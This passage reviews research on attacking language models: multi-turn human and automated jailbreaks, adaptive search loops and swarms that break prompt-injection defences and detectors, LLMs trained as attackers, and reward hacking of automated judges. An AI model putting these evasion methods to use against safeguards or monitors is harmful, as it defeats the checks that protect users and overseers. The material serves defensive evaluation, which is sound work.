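- getting the model to repeat or expand a harmful statement
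- a series of harmless-looking steps
- supplying text meant to force a particular output
- hiding the request among other material or in altered wording
- asking for a particular format
- putting the request in a fictional, urgent or emotional setting

Red teamers chose only the main tactic, even when a conversation combined several. The labels are therefore of limited use for studying combinations.

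Li and colleagues removed the models' answers and many behaviours related to biological, chemical and computer security from the public MHJ dataset. The red teamers had about 685 counted successes on HarmBench across the four defences, and more than a fifth of these are missing from the public set. A defence that blocks everything in MHJ may therefore still be weak on some of the most serious subjects. Researchers must apply for access, and Li and colleagues allow only non-commercial use.

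*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), which examines ways to detect jailbreaks in long conversations, cites MHJ as proof that skilled people exploit the flow of a conversation in ways that single-turn programs do not reproduce. This accurately describes the 2024 result, but that result does not separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of using multiple turns, because only the humans could hold a conversation.

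### Conversation as an explanation

Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench, 91.6% took more than one turn. The single-turn successes, if spread evenly across the defences, would cover about 4% of the behaviours on RR, 6% on LAT and 7% on DERTA, which is less than the ensemble covered on each. People limited to a single message would surely have done better, because they would have spent all 30 minutes writing one. Nobody ran that test, so the study doesn't show whether people would still have beaten the ensemble without multi-turn attacks.

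Li and colleagues considered adding Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that Microsoft researchers had published in April 2024, but left it out because its code was not yet available. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and uses the model's own answers to move towards the harmful request.

A later experiment shows how much this omission may have mattered. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran an automated version of Crescendo on the same RR model, with 20 attempts at each of ten harmful objectives. Each attempt could last up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times. The automated attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts. Human red teamers had succeeded on 51.7% of the behaviours tested on this model, and the six single-turn attacks combined had succeeded on 8.3%.

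These figures measure different things. The 54.2% is a success rate per attempt on ten objectives, scored by a language model whose judgments did not always match the researchers'. It therefore doesn't prove that Crescendo matches people, though it makes it hard to argue that only people could get past RR.

To find the reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the RR model's internal representations. It was 99.9% accurate on single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations. The more of the earlier conversation the model had in its input, the fewer words of the final answer the classifier marked as harmful. The number usually dropped sharply as soon as one earlier exchange was included. Five conversations is a small sample, but the finding fits how RR works. RR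 responds to harmful representations, so it would not respond to a harmful answer if the earlier conversation made the model represent that answer as harmless.

An attack may not need separate turns to work. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation into one user message, the model's representations hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed the user's side of each MHJ conversation into a single message. On four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the condensed attacks had ASRs of 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than those of the original conversations.

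This comparison favours the condensed versions. Ha and colleagues tried three layouts for each conversation and could take the best, which gave the attacker extra attempts. The original conversations were also at a disadvantage, because people had written each message in reply to one model's answers, and a different model would answer differently. The four models also lacked the defences from the 2024 study. Still, the results suggest that much of people's success came from what they wrote, and that conversation may have helped them mainly to find out what to write.

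Automated attackers can also benefit from multi-turn conversations. The one in *AutoAdv* (2025) had an attack success rate (ASR) of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, though some of that increase probably came simply from having more attempts.

### More people, more time and a weak ensemble

Up to three red teamers could try each behaviour, which raises the human ASR just as running several attacks raises their combined ASR. Even if all 240 behaviours had received three attempts, 124 successes on RR would mean that at least 17.2% of attempts succeeded, about twice the ensemble's ASR. On LAT the minimum is 25.1%, two and a half times the ensemble's ASR. Extra red teamers therefore cannot explain the gap on these two models. On DERTA the minimum is 29.3%, well below the ensemble's 68.3%, so repeated attempts could account for the human lead there.

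The people could also send any number of queries within their 30 minutes, while the programs stopped after a set number of steps. Such differences in limits can affect comparisons between programs too. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks and found that their ranking changed substantially when they had equal limits on turns, retries and strategies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people cost far more than the programs and that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. They also note that real attackers could spend longer than 30 minutes on the few requests they care about. They warn against treating the results as a "one-to-one comparison" with the programs or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

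The programs' default settings also weakened them. GCG aims for an agreeable opening, but RR can let the opening through and still disrupt the harmful answer that follows. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), standard GCG succeeded on only 1–2% of behaviours on a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, in line with the 2.9% in the 2024 study. When the researchers made GCG aim for answers that were harmful as a whole, its ASR rose to between 21% and 23%. This was more than twice the six-attack ensemble's ASR on RR, although the two tests may have used different behaviours.

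An earlier result had suggested that RR was weaker than its performance against ordinary prompts implied. In July 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100% ASR on circuit-breaker models with an embedding-space attack. Li and colleagues excluded such attacks because a user typing into a chat window could not carry them out. That was reasonable for a study of realistic misuse, but it left open whether a program could do as well using only text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later described an automated attack that did, reaching 100% on HarmBench against circuit breakers. The 2024 gap between the six programs and human red teamers therefore partly reflected the weakness of those programs.

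## Search loops that revise an attack after each reply

The six automated attacks in the 2024 comparison ran at their default settings against every defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that such tests reveal little about a defence, because a determined attacker studies it and keeps revising the attack until something works. They tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences.

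### One loop, run in four ways

The paper describes most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising candidates and updates whatever will produce the next round. Programs and people can both follow this loop.

| Method | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Use gradients to find promising token swaps | Calculate how probable the wanted answer has become | Keep the best swaps | Change the prompt |
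| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model writes a prompt | A scoring program rates the response | Favour high-scoring attempts | Change the attacker model's weights |
| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites earlier candidates | A critic model rates the response | Keep the best candidate of each kind | Change the pool of candidates |
| People | Write or edit a prompt | Watch what the target does | Keep what worked | Rethink the approach |

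The team used gradient search (GCG) against only one defence, because small changes in wording affect a model's behaviour unpredictably and gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.

Reinforcement learning improves the attacker itself. The attacker started as a language model with no safety training. In each session, it wrote a prompt, saw the defended model's response and a score, reflected on both, and tried again, for five rounds. The best of the five scores counted as the session's result. After 32 sessions on the same example, a training algorithm called GRPO made the attacker more likely to repeat choices from sessions that scored above average.

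These attacks used information that an ordinary user would not have. For the reinforcement-learning attacks, the team gave the attacker model the method section of the paper that introduced the defence. The scores also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the target model, so the attacker could detect when a prompt made the wanted answer slightly more likely. Calculating perplexity requires the target's output probabilities, which a chat window does not show. In tests of separate detectors, the evolutionary search received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict.

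Nasr and colleagues also allowed large amounts of computation. They assume, as is usual in computer security, that an attacker knows how the system works and has ample resources, and they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Their results therefore show that successful attacks exist, but not how long an uninformed attacker would take to find one.

### The evolutionary search

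The evolutionary attack is based on OpenEvolve, an open-source program that uses language models to improve text or code step by step. A controller stores earlier candidates and picks some to build on, including strong and random ones. A language model called the mutator (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads them, along with their scores and the target's responses, and writes new versions. The controller inserts these into the target's input and records what the target does. Another language model, the critic, scores the outcome from 1 to 10. The search can query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

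The simplest score would record only whether the target did what the attacker wanted. Every candidate would then have the same score until one succeeded, so the controller would have no basis for choosing among them, and the search would amount to trying rewrites at random.

Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of tries an attack needs, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a prompt works only if it has three properties, and each new version has an independent one in ten chance of having each property. Without partial credit, the attacker must get all three at once, which takes 1,000 tries on average. If the attacker can tell from the score when a prompt has one of the properties, and can keep it while looking for the next, the average is about 30 tries. Reinforcement learning has the same problem without partial credit, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of sessions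 that all score zero.

An attack can earn partial credit without a critic. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents call a particular tool with particular values. An attempt earned 0.4 if the agent called the right tool, and up to 0.6 more depending on the values. If the agent got two of three values right and put a wrong number in the third, the attempt scored 0.82. Only a score above 0.99 counted as a success, but the attacker could see from the lower scores which candidates were close.

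A critic model is more flexible but less accurate. Hofer and colleagues compared the critic's ratings in their tree search with a program that checked whether the attacker's action had happened. The critic missed no successful attacks, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful on a small Qwen model had worked, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. These mistakes did not inflate the attack success rate, because the program determined the final results, but they led the search toward candidates that did not work.

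### Keeping the pool varied

A search that keeps only its highest-scoring candidates can soon fill its pool with variations on one idea. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single harmfulness score can repeatedly select the same family of attacks. Rewriting those attacks further will not help if that family cannot get past the defence.

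Nasr and colleagues used an algorithm called MAP-Elites to keep other kinds of candidates in the pool. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate it with a search for fast robots. The user chooses some features, such as height and weight, and divides the possible values into a grid. Each cell holds at most one robot, the fastest found so far with that height and weight. After filling some cells with random designs, the algorithm repeats four steps:

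1. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its robot.
2. Measure the copy's height, weight and speed.
3. Find the cell for that height and weight.
4. Store the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy is faster than the robot already in it.

MAP-Elites can therefore keep a tall, slow robot even if all the short ones are faster. This helps because the search may reach the best design by modifying worse ones, which an ordinary search would discard. In preliminary experiments, Mouret and Clune found that the best design from MAP-Elites was often better than the one from searches that looked only for the best.

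The grid sorted attack prompts by length and diversity. A long prompt that scores 4 can stay in the archive even when short ones score 7, and the mutator may later improve it. The controller also kept several separate groups of candidates, called islands.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) had already used MAP-Elites for red teaming, with a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Its mutator adapted prompts from one cell to fit another, so a prompt about planning a crime could be adapted into one about fraud. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This figure is a share of prompts on different subjects, so it isn't comparable to an ASR on a fixed list of behaviours. *T-MAP* (2026) applies a similar grid to agents that use tools.

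On a fixed list of 100 behaviours, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 with 1,000 prompts, while PAIR succeeded on 11 with 2,000 prompts from the same mutator model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged those successes. Under the benchmark's own classifier, Rainbow Teaming still did better, but its count fell to seven and PAIR's fell to one.

A grid does not guarantee variety. Samvelyan and colleagues discarded new prompts that were too similar to their parents. When they removed this filter, the archive's ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap in wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had copied effective prompts into many cells with little change. A grid based on length and diversity, like the one in the 2025 attack, could also hold several versions of the same tactic.

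It is unclear how much MAP-Elites contributed to the 2025 results. It did better in a few settings than a simpler evolutionary algorithm with a single pool, but Nasr and colleagues, who tried both, doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. Their search used encodings, foreign languages, data formats and fake system messages without any specific instruction to do so. At a glance, they saw no completely new strategy.

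### Reward hacking

An automated attacker may find a way to raise its score without achieving the tester's real goal, which is called reward hacking. StruQ is a defence that trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. One test of StruQ is whether an attacker can make the model print a chosen phrase. In one version of the test, the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the surrounding prompt. It soon learned to get a high score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. That score was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ.

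The risk is greater when a language model does the scoring, because an attack can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. This was especially important for their HarmBench results, because the attacker's score included the HarmBench classifier's output.

Samvelyan and colleagues tried to limit reward hacking by having their judge pick the less safe of two responses. Language models agree with people more often when comparing responses than when scoring each one separately. Comparisons can also separate candidates that have reached the top of a fixed scale. Even so, automatic judges can overcount successes. In a separate test on cybersecurity, automatic scoring counted every prompt in the archives as a success on four models, while human experts put the figure between 80% and 94%.

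### Results on the 12 defences

For each defence, the table shows the attack that Nasr and colleagues chose and its ASR, except where stated. The evolutionary search results are on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text, such as fetched documents, so the model can tell it from instructions | Evolutionary search | 99% |
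| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Evolutionary search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | Reinforcement learning; gradient search | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts internal representations of harmful text | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
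| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detects suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
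| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | Evolutionary search | 89% |

Only the tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers used jailbreaks, with requests from HarmBench. The other ten used prompt injections, so the paper has much broader evidence on injections than on jailbreaks.

The tests with evolutionary search used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The team selected 80 scenarios and compared its search with AgentDojo's fixed attack template. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios and the template in none. A developer who ran only the template might have concluded that the model needed no further protection.

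GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack than Gemini was in the table. The search's ASR on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% with no defence to 47% with Spotlighting, a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios, and was 49% with PIGuard. The drop with Spotlighting is an exception to the paper's conclusion that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs would reach a high ASR on this model too.

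PIGuard held up better than the other detectors on Gemini, but it also cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% without a defence to 39%. A detector that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks, and it is unclear from the paper whether PIGuard would still resist the search if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Results against the MELON defence show how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it to summarise the material it fetched instead of carrying out the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material, and MELON flags it. When the search had no information about this mechanism, its attack success rate reached 76% on a Llama model, because some injections happened to work only in the original run.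 When it had full access to MELON's paper and code, it quickly found injections that applied only to the user's real task, and the rate rose to 95%.

Against Data Sentinel, the attacker did poorly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and improved quickly. Its final solution redefined the task so that the model could follow the attacker's instruction without appearing to abandon the user's. However, the score included how readily the detector repeated its secret key, information a real attacker would not normally have.

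The team skipped defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text. In most of the selected scenarios, injected text could not have changed the plan, so the attack would have failed. Such defences suit only some tasks, and a fair test would need scenarios where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions against an attacker who knows the rules those defences enforce.

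### Choosing an attack for each defence

A fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack runs the same attacks at the same settings on every defence. Nasr and colleagues instead examined each defence and chose the attack they thought most likely to break it, so they could use their whole budget on that attack and adjust its scoring to the defence. A fixed ensemble may use much of its budget on attacks that the defence's designers prepared for.

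Choosing attacks individually makes the results harder to compare. The 12 figures come from different benchmarks, attacks and levels of access, and the paper warns against using them to rank defences. They also depend on the researchers' judgement, since an attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack was a poor choice. PIGuard's 71%, for example, might have been higher if the team had tried reinforcement learning.

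The results also give little information about union coverage. RPO is the only defence in the table tested against two automated attacks. Their ASRs were 98% and 96%, so if both ran on the same requests, the union is between 98% and 100% and the weaker attack added at most two points. For the other defences, the paper does not show whether another automated method would have broken the scenarios that survived.

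Testers can also run several adaptive attacks side by side. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses six black-box attacks, including a genetic search, TAP and attackers trained with reinforcement learning, on 40 AgentDojo cases. Its comparison of defences reports the highest attack success rate that any single attack reached, not the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

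Nasr and colleagues advise against designing defences to stop their particular attacks, since a defence could be trained to stop them and remain weak against others. They want evaluators to try as hard as possible to break each defence, which requires some new work every time.

### The contest between people and the search

The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes and had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, and wrote text for the platform to insert into material the agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the text and try again. The platform hid the models' names and whether a defence was in place.

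A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. The shortest successful entry in a challenge won $200, and others could take the prize by finding a shorter one. Seven top scorers won further prizes, including $8,000 for first place. These rules encouraged people to keep experimenting after someone had solved a challenge.

They also make the success rate per submission a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard detector and 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have made attacks easier. Participants may have reused prompts that had worked elsewhere, or submitted many shortened versions of one success.

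For a fairer comparison, the team took the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the evolutionary search had covered. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%) within 800 queries. People also generally needed fewer queries, and the best participant used as few as 50.

| Attacker | Success on the 29 scenarios |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
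| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Evolutionary search | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The 100% figure is hard to reconcile with some of the contest's other results, such as a 0.0% success rate per submission for GPT-5 with the Protect AI detector. Rounding could hide a few successes among thousands of attempts. Some entries may also have failed in the contest, which required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, but succeeded in the comparison with the search, which counted only the attacker's.

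People also had a large advantage in numbers in the collective result. Up to about 500 people worked on each scenario independently, while the search ran once, without restarts. If 300 people tried 50 prompts each, they would make 15,000 attempts, compared with the search's 800. They would also start from 300 different points, which may matter more than the number of attempts, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

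Restarts would probably have helped the search considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of at least one success would be about 90% with two runs and about 97% with three. The true gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others. The search's failure in nine scenarios therefore does not prove that it was unable to solve them.

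Comparing the search with individuals removes the human group's advantage in numbers. The best participant led by only about two scenarios out of 29, which could easily be chance. That person was also the best of three, and people who attempted every scenario may have been unusually skilled or persistent. Participants could also spend hours on one scenario and minutes on another, while the search followed the same procedure each time.

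The search had one advantage, which was that it saw the detectors' confidence scores, while the people did not know which defence they faced. The results are good evidence that a large group of people finds injections that one automated run misses, but much weaker evidence that a skilled individual is better than the search, because the search beat two of the three people who attempted everything.

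### A swarm of attackers

By November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered earlier searches of this kind fairly simplistic and mostly ineffective against new models. Their attack replaces the single mutator with eight teams of two agents. Each agent can test 20 candidates, for a total of 320, and can read the best candidates from all teams. Teammates share notes, and each team receives a summary of the other teams' notes. Each team starts with a suggested strategy, usually drawn from earlier successes.

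The researchers tested 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was an unrelated but usually harmless action, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. They wanted to measure whether a model follows injected instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. They also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini models. The table shows their results converted to ASRs.

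| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

The swarm's attack success rate (ASR) kept rising after 150 queries, unlike that of the 2025 search. On Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target, it more than doubled between 150 queries and the full query budget. The test did not compare the swarm with one agent given the same number of queries, so the gain could come from the stronger attacker model as well as from teamwork.

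Saving successes from one scenario for use in later ones also raised the ASR considerably. With Gemini 4 Argon attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ASR after 150 queries was 65% when the swarm had no list of strategies, 66% when it had a fixed list, and 95% when it started with an empty list and added each new success.

Success rates were much lower on AgentDojo, where the attacker's goals are harmful. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual protections in place, a version of the swarm run by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. An existing open-source attack succeeded in two.

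Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that human red teaming may be close to its limit on some models, because fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a public contest work on recent Gemini models. That figure does not measure how often people would succeed if they could see Gemini 4 Argon's responses and revise their attacks, as the swarm did.

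## Language models used as red teamers

In an evolutionary search, a language model writes the attacks, but a separate program decides which ones to keep and build on. A capable enough model can make those decisions itself. Like a human red teamer, it can plan an attack, try it, work out from the target's answer why the attack failed, and then reword it or switch tactics.

A language model used as a red teamer can replace a fixed list of attacks. It can use any tactic it learned about in training, combine several in one message, and drop those that don't work on the target. But testers can't predict which tactics it will use, and it may keep repeating the same few, as early versions of OpenAI's attacker model did.

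### Commercial models as attackers

Most commercial models refuse to help with jailbreaking, so attacks such as PAIR have usually relied on weaker open models to write their prompts. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, found a way to use stronger ones. An experienced red teamer at Scale AI wrote a long conversation that persuades a model to take part in red teaming, followed by general advice on technique. The red teamer developed it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it worked unchanged on 10 of the 12 other models the team tried. The exceptions were an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept reverting to refusals, and DeepSeek-R1, which misunderstood its role.

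The attacker then works without human help, in cycles of three stages:

1. The attacker receives a harmful behaviour and a strategy, and plans its approach.
2. It holds a conversation with the target, usually of three or six turns.
3. A judge model reports whether the attack worked and why, and the attacker writes a plan for improving it.

The attacker first chooses its own approach, then tries, in a fixed order, eight strategies that experienced red teamers wrote, stopping when an attempt succeeds. Failed attempts stay in the attacker's input so it can learn from them. After ten failures with one strategy, the system clears the record and moves on to the next. The attacker can therefore hold up to 90 conversations per behaviour.

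Before the attacks began, people wrote the opening conversation, the eight strategies, and the instructions for planning and debriefing. In early trials they also gave the attacker model feedback; later, fixed prompts did this instead. The model wrote the attacks and adapted them to each behaviour and target.

The team first let the attacker judge its own success, which produced many false positives. In the final version, GPT-4o judges each conversation, and o3 rechecks the apparent successes using different instructions. The attacker never sees o3's verdicts, so it can't learn to exploit them.

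### Results on an easy and a harder target

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best attacker against GPT-4o, with an ASR of 97.5% (195 of 200 HarmBench behaviours). Kritz and colleagues describe this as matching expert human red teamers. The six people they compared it with worked for Scale AI, and each had red-teamed between two and six leading models. As in the 2024 study, up to three of them tried each behaviour, for 30 minutes per person. Only people checked the human jailbreaks, whereas the 2024 study added a final check by GPT-4o.

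GPT-4o was too easy a target to show much about whether language models or people are better red teamers. The attacking model failed on only five behaviours, so people could have beaten it by at most 2.5 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target. o3 was the best model attacker against it, with an attack success rate of 60.5%, but the best of the other methods in the comparison did better. Those methods included human red teamers and Best-of-N, which had reached 78%.

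The human-written strategies helped more on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on GPT-4o, whichever model was the attacker. Some of that gain may have come from extra attempts, since an attacker that failed with its own ideas got up to 80 more conversations. The team had found that more than ten cycles with one strategy added little, which suggests the new strategies also contributed. A clearer test would have given the attacker the same 80 conversations to continue with its own ideas.

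The attacking models needed feedback from the target. On GPT-4o, none of them found a useful attack in its first cycle, so a tester who sampled many first attempts and stopped there would have badly underestimated them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, needed fewer cycles to find a successful attack. Non-reasoning models could still do well when people supplied the strategy.

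The attackers also combined tactics without a separate program to choose them. One message from o3 used a professional justification, a historical setting and euphemisms, with enough detail to sound like an expert's. WildTeaming and UniAttack build this kind of combination from a stock of tactics.

All of these attacks were jailbreaks, in which the attacker sent messages to the target directly and tried to get harmful text. The results don't show how well the same attackers would plant instructions in a document.

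### The capability gap

Kritz and colleagues also had models attack copies of themselves. On 50 behaviours, newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded much more often than older ones such as GPT-4o. As models get stronger, their ability to attack can therefore improve more than their ability to resist attacks.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied what happens when the attacking model is more or less capable than its target. They trained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing requests, then used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave more than 600 pairs of attacker and target.

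Each attacker ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. The attacker could make up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench behaviours. For each combination of attacker and target, the researchers kept the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any one of the four attacks achieved. Together, the four attacks may have succeeded on more behaviours than the best one did alone.

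They measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from mathematics to law. An attacker's average ASR rose roughly in line with its score. A target's vulnerability fell as its own score rose, and fell fastest once it had overtaken the strongest attacker. To describe both effects at once, the researchers defined the capability gap as:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

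Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches a scale from 0 to 1 so that it has no upper or lower limit. The median relation across targets was:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the two models have the same score, the gap is 0 and the predicted ASR is 31%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, the predicted ASR is 71%. If those scores are swapped, it is 8%.

A tester who keeps using the same attacker model should therefore expect lower success rates on newer targets, even if developers have not improved the targets' safety training. When a stronger open model appears, testers can use it to attack older systems more easily, even though those systems have not changed.

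Replacing the judge seems less useful than replacing the attacker. Changing the judge inside PAIR had little effect on success over 25 attempts. A better judge only made its top-ranked prompt more likely to work. A model's success as an attacker correlated more strongly with its exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with those in science and engineering. That would make sense if jailbreaking depends partly on persuasion, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

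### A forecast for human red teamers

Panfilov and colleagues used their formula to forecast how well human red teamers will do against future models. They assumed that a human red teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the predictions from the median relation.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted human ASR |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |

No people took part in the study, so these figures depend on treating an exam score as a measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking. They also change sharply with small differences in score near the top of the scale. Raising the target's score from 95% to 97% would cut the predicted human ASR from 11% to 5%, although two points on an exam may mean little in practice.

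The human results from 2024 allow a rough check of the formula. Three of the defended models in that study were versions of Llama 3 8B, which scores about 40% on MMLU-Pro. The formula predicts a human ASR of about 98% for a model with that score, but the red teamers' ASRs ranged from 51.7% to 87.9%. Panfilov and colleagues had excluded Llama 3 8B and the three Llama 2 models from the median because they were unusually robust for their scores. Safety training can move a model's ASR far from the prediction.

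The formula also misses some ways an attacker can improve. People reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, while each attack in this study started afresh for every behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with special training may be much better than its exam score suggests. The formula also predicts a 31% success rate for any model attacking itself, but Kritz and colleagues found that newer models succeeded more often, perhaps because they made better use of feedback over many cycles.

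The general direction is still believable. The relation fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, also predicted attack success on closed reasoning models fairly well. But the forecast is weak evidence about when human red teaming will stop working, and it covers only jailbreaks.

### Training an attacker against changing defenders

OpenAI has since trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026, *GPT-Red*). The company started with GPT-5.5 and gave it roughly as much reinforcement learning as its recent commercial models receive after their initial training. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

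GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. A simplified round of training has six steps:

1. The system picks a task, a defender model, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as making the defender leak a key.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, in which case it earns nothing.
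4. If the attack passes, the system inserts it and lets the defender carry on with the task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the defenders kept learning, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever one learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. In smaller experiments, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. Attackers trained without this competition did well mainly against the defender they had trained against.

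In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to search for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded on one did not always work on the other eight. If a single attack had beaten them all, training would have given GPT-Red little incentive to learn others.

This supports using trained attackers for variety, but the evidence is limited. Wallace and colleagues judged the diversity of GPT-Red's attacks mostly by reading them and did not report how many distinct tactics GPT-Red used on a fixed list of scenarios.

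### Keeping the attacks valid

If the rules allow it, an attacker model that can edit its target's input will make changes that no outsider could make, such as altering how a search tool works. GPT-Red could therefore alter only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models checked its edits, for instance by testing whether a fake tool response had the right format and length.

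The jailbreak tasks had two further filters. One rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only requested a change to it, such as a translation, because an attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejected messages that did not look like a plausible conversation with a user.

Wallace and colleagues consider these checks highly effective, based on a qualitative review. Some of their published examples suggest that loopholes remained, at least in the direct injection tasks. In one, the developer had banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The grading program counted the answer as a violation, though the developer probably had no objection to Chinese. The team says its attackers often exploit ambiguities like this. Some successful direct injections may therefore result from a poorly written rule rather than a model's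 failure to follow its instructions.

### Practising on the target

During an attack, GPT-Red writes a draft to a file and sends it to the defender through a tool, which returns what the defender did. Depending on the task, the tool may also return a judge's feedback and the defender's token probabilities. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and send it again.

A language model used as a red teamer can also write programs to do the testing. In one published example, it wrote a script that sent five versions of an attack five times each and counted the answers. In another, it worked out a secret PIN through a series of questions that each narrowed the range of possible numbers. A human red teamer might have the same ideas but would take much longer to carry them out by hand.

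Wallace and colleagues measured how much the feedback helps by comparing two methods that used the same number of queries. An attacker model either wrote independent attacks or used the tool to revise its attack after each answer. Revising gave a higher attack success rate, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

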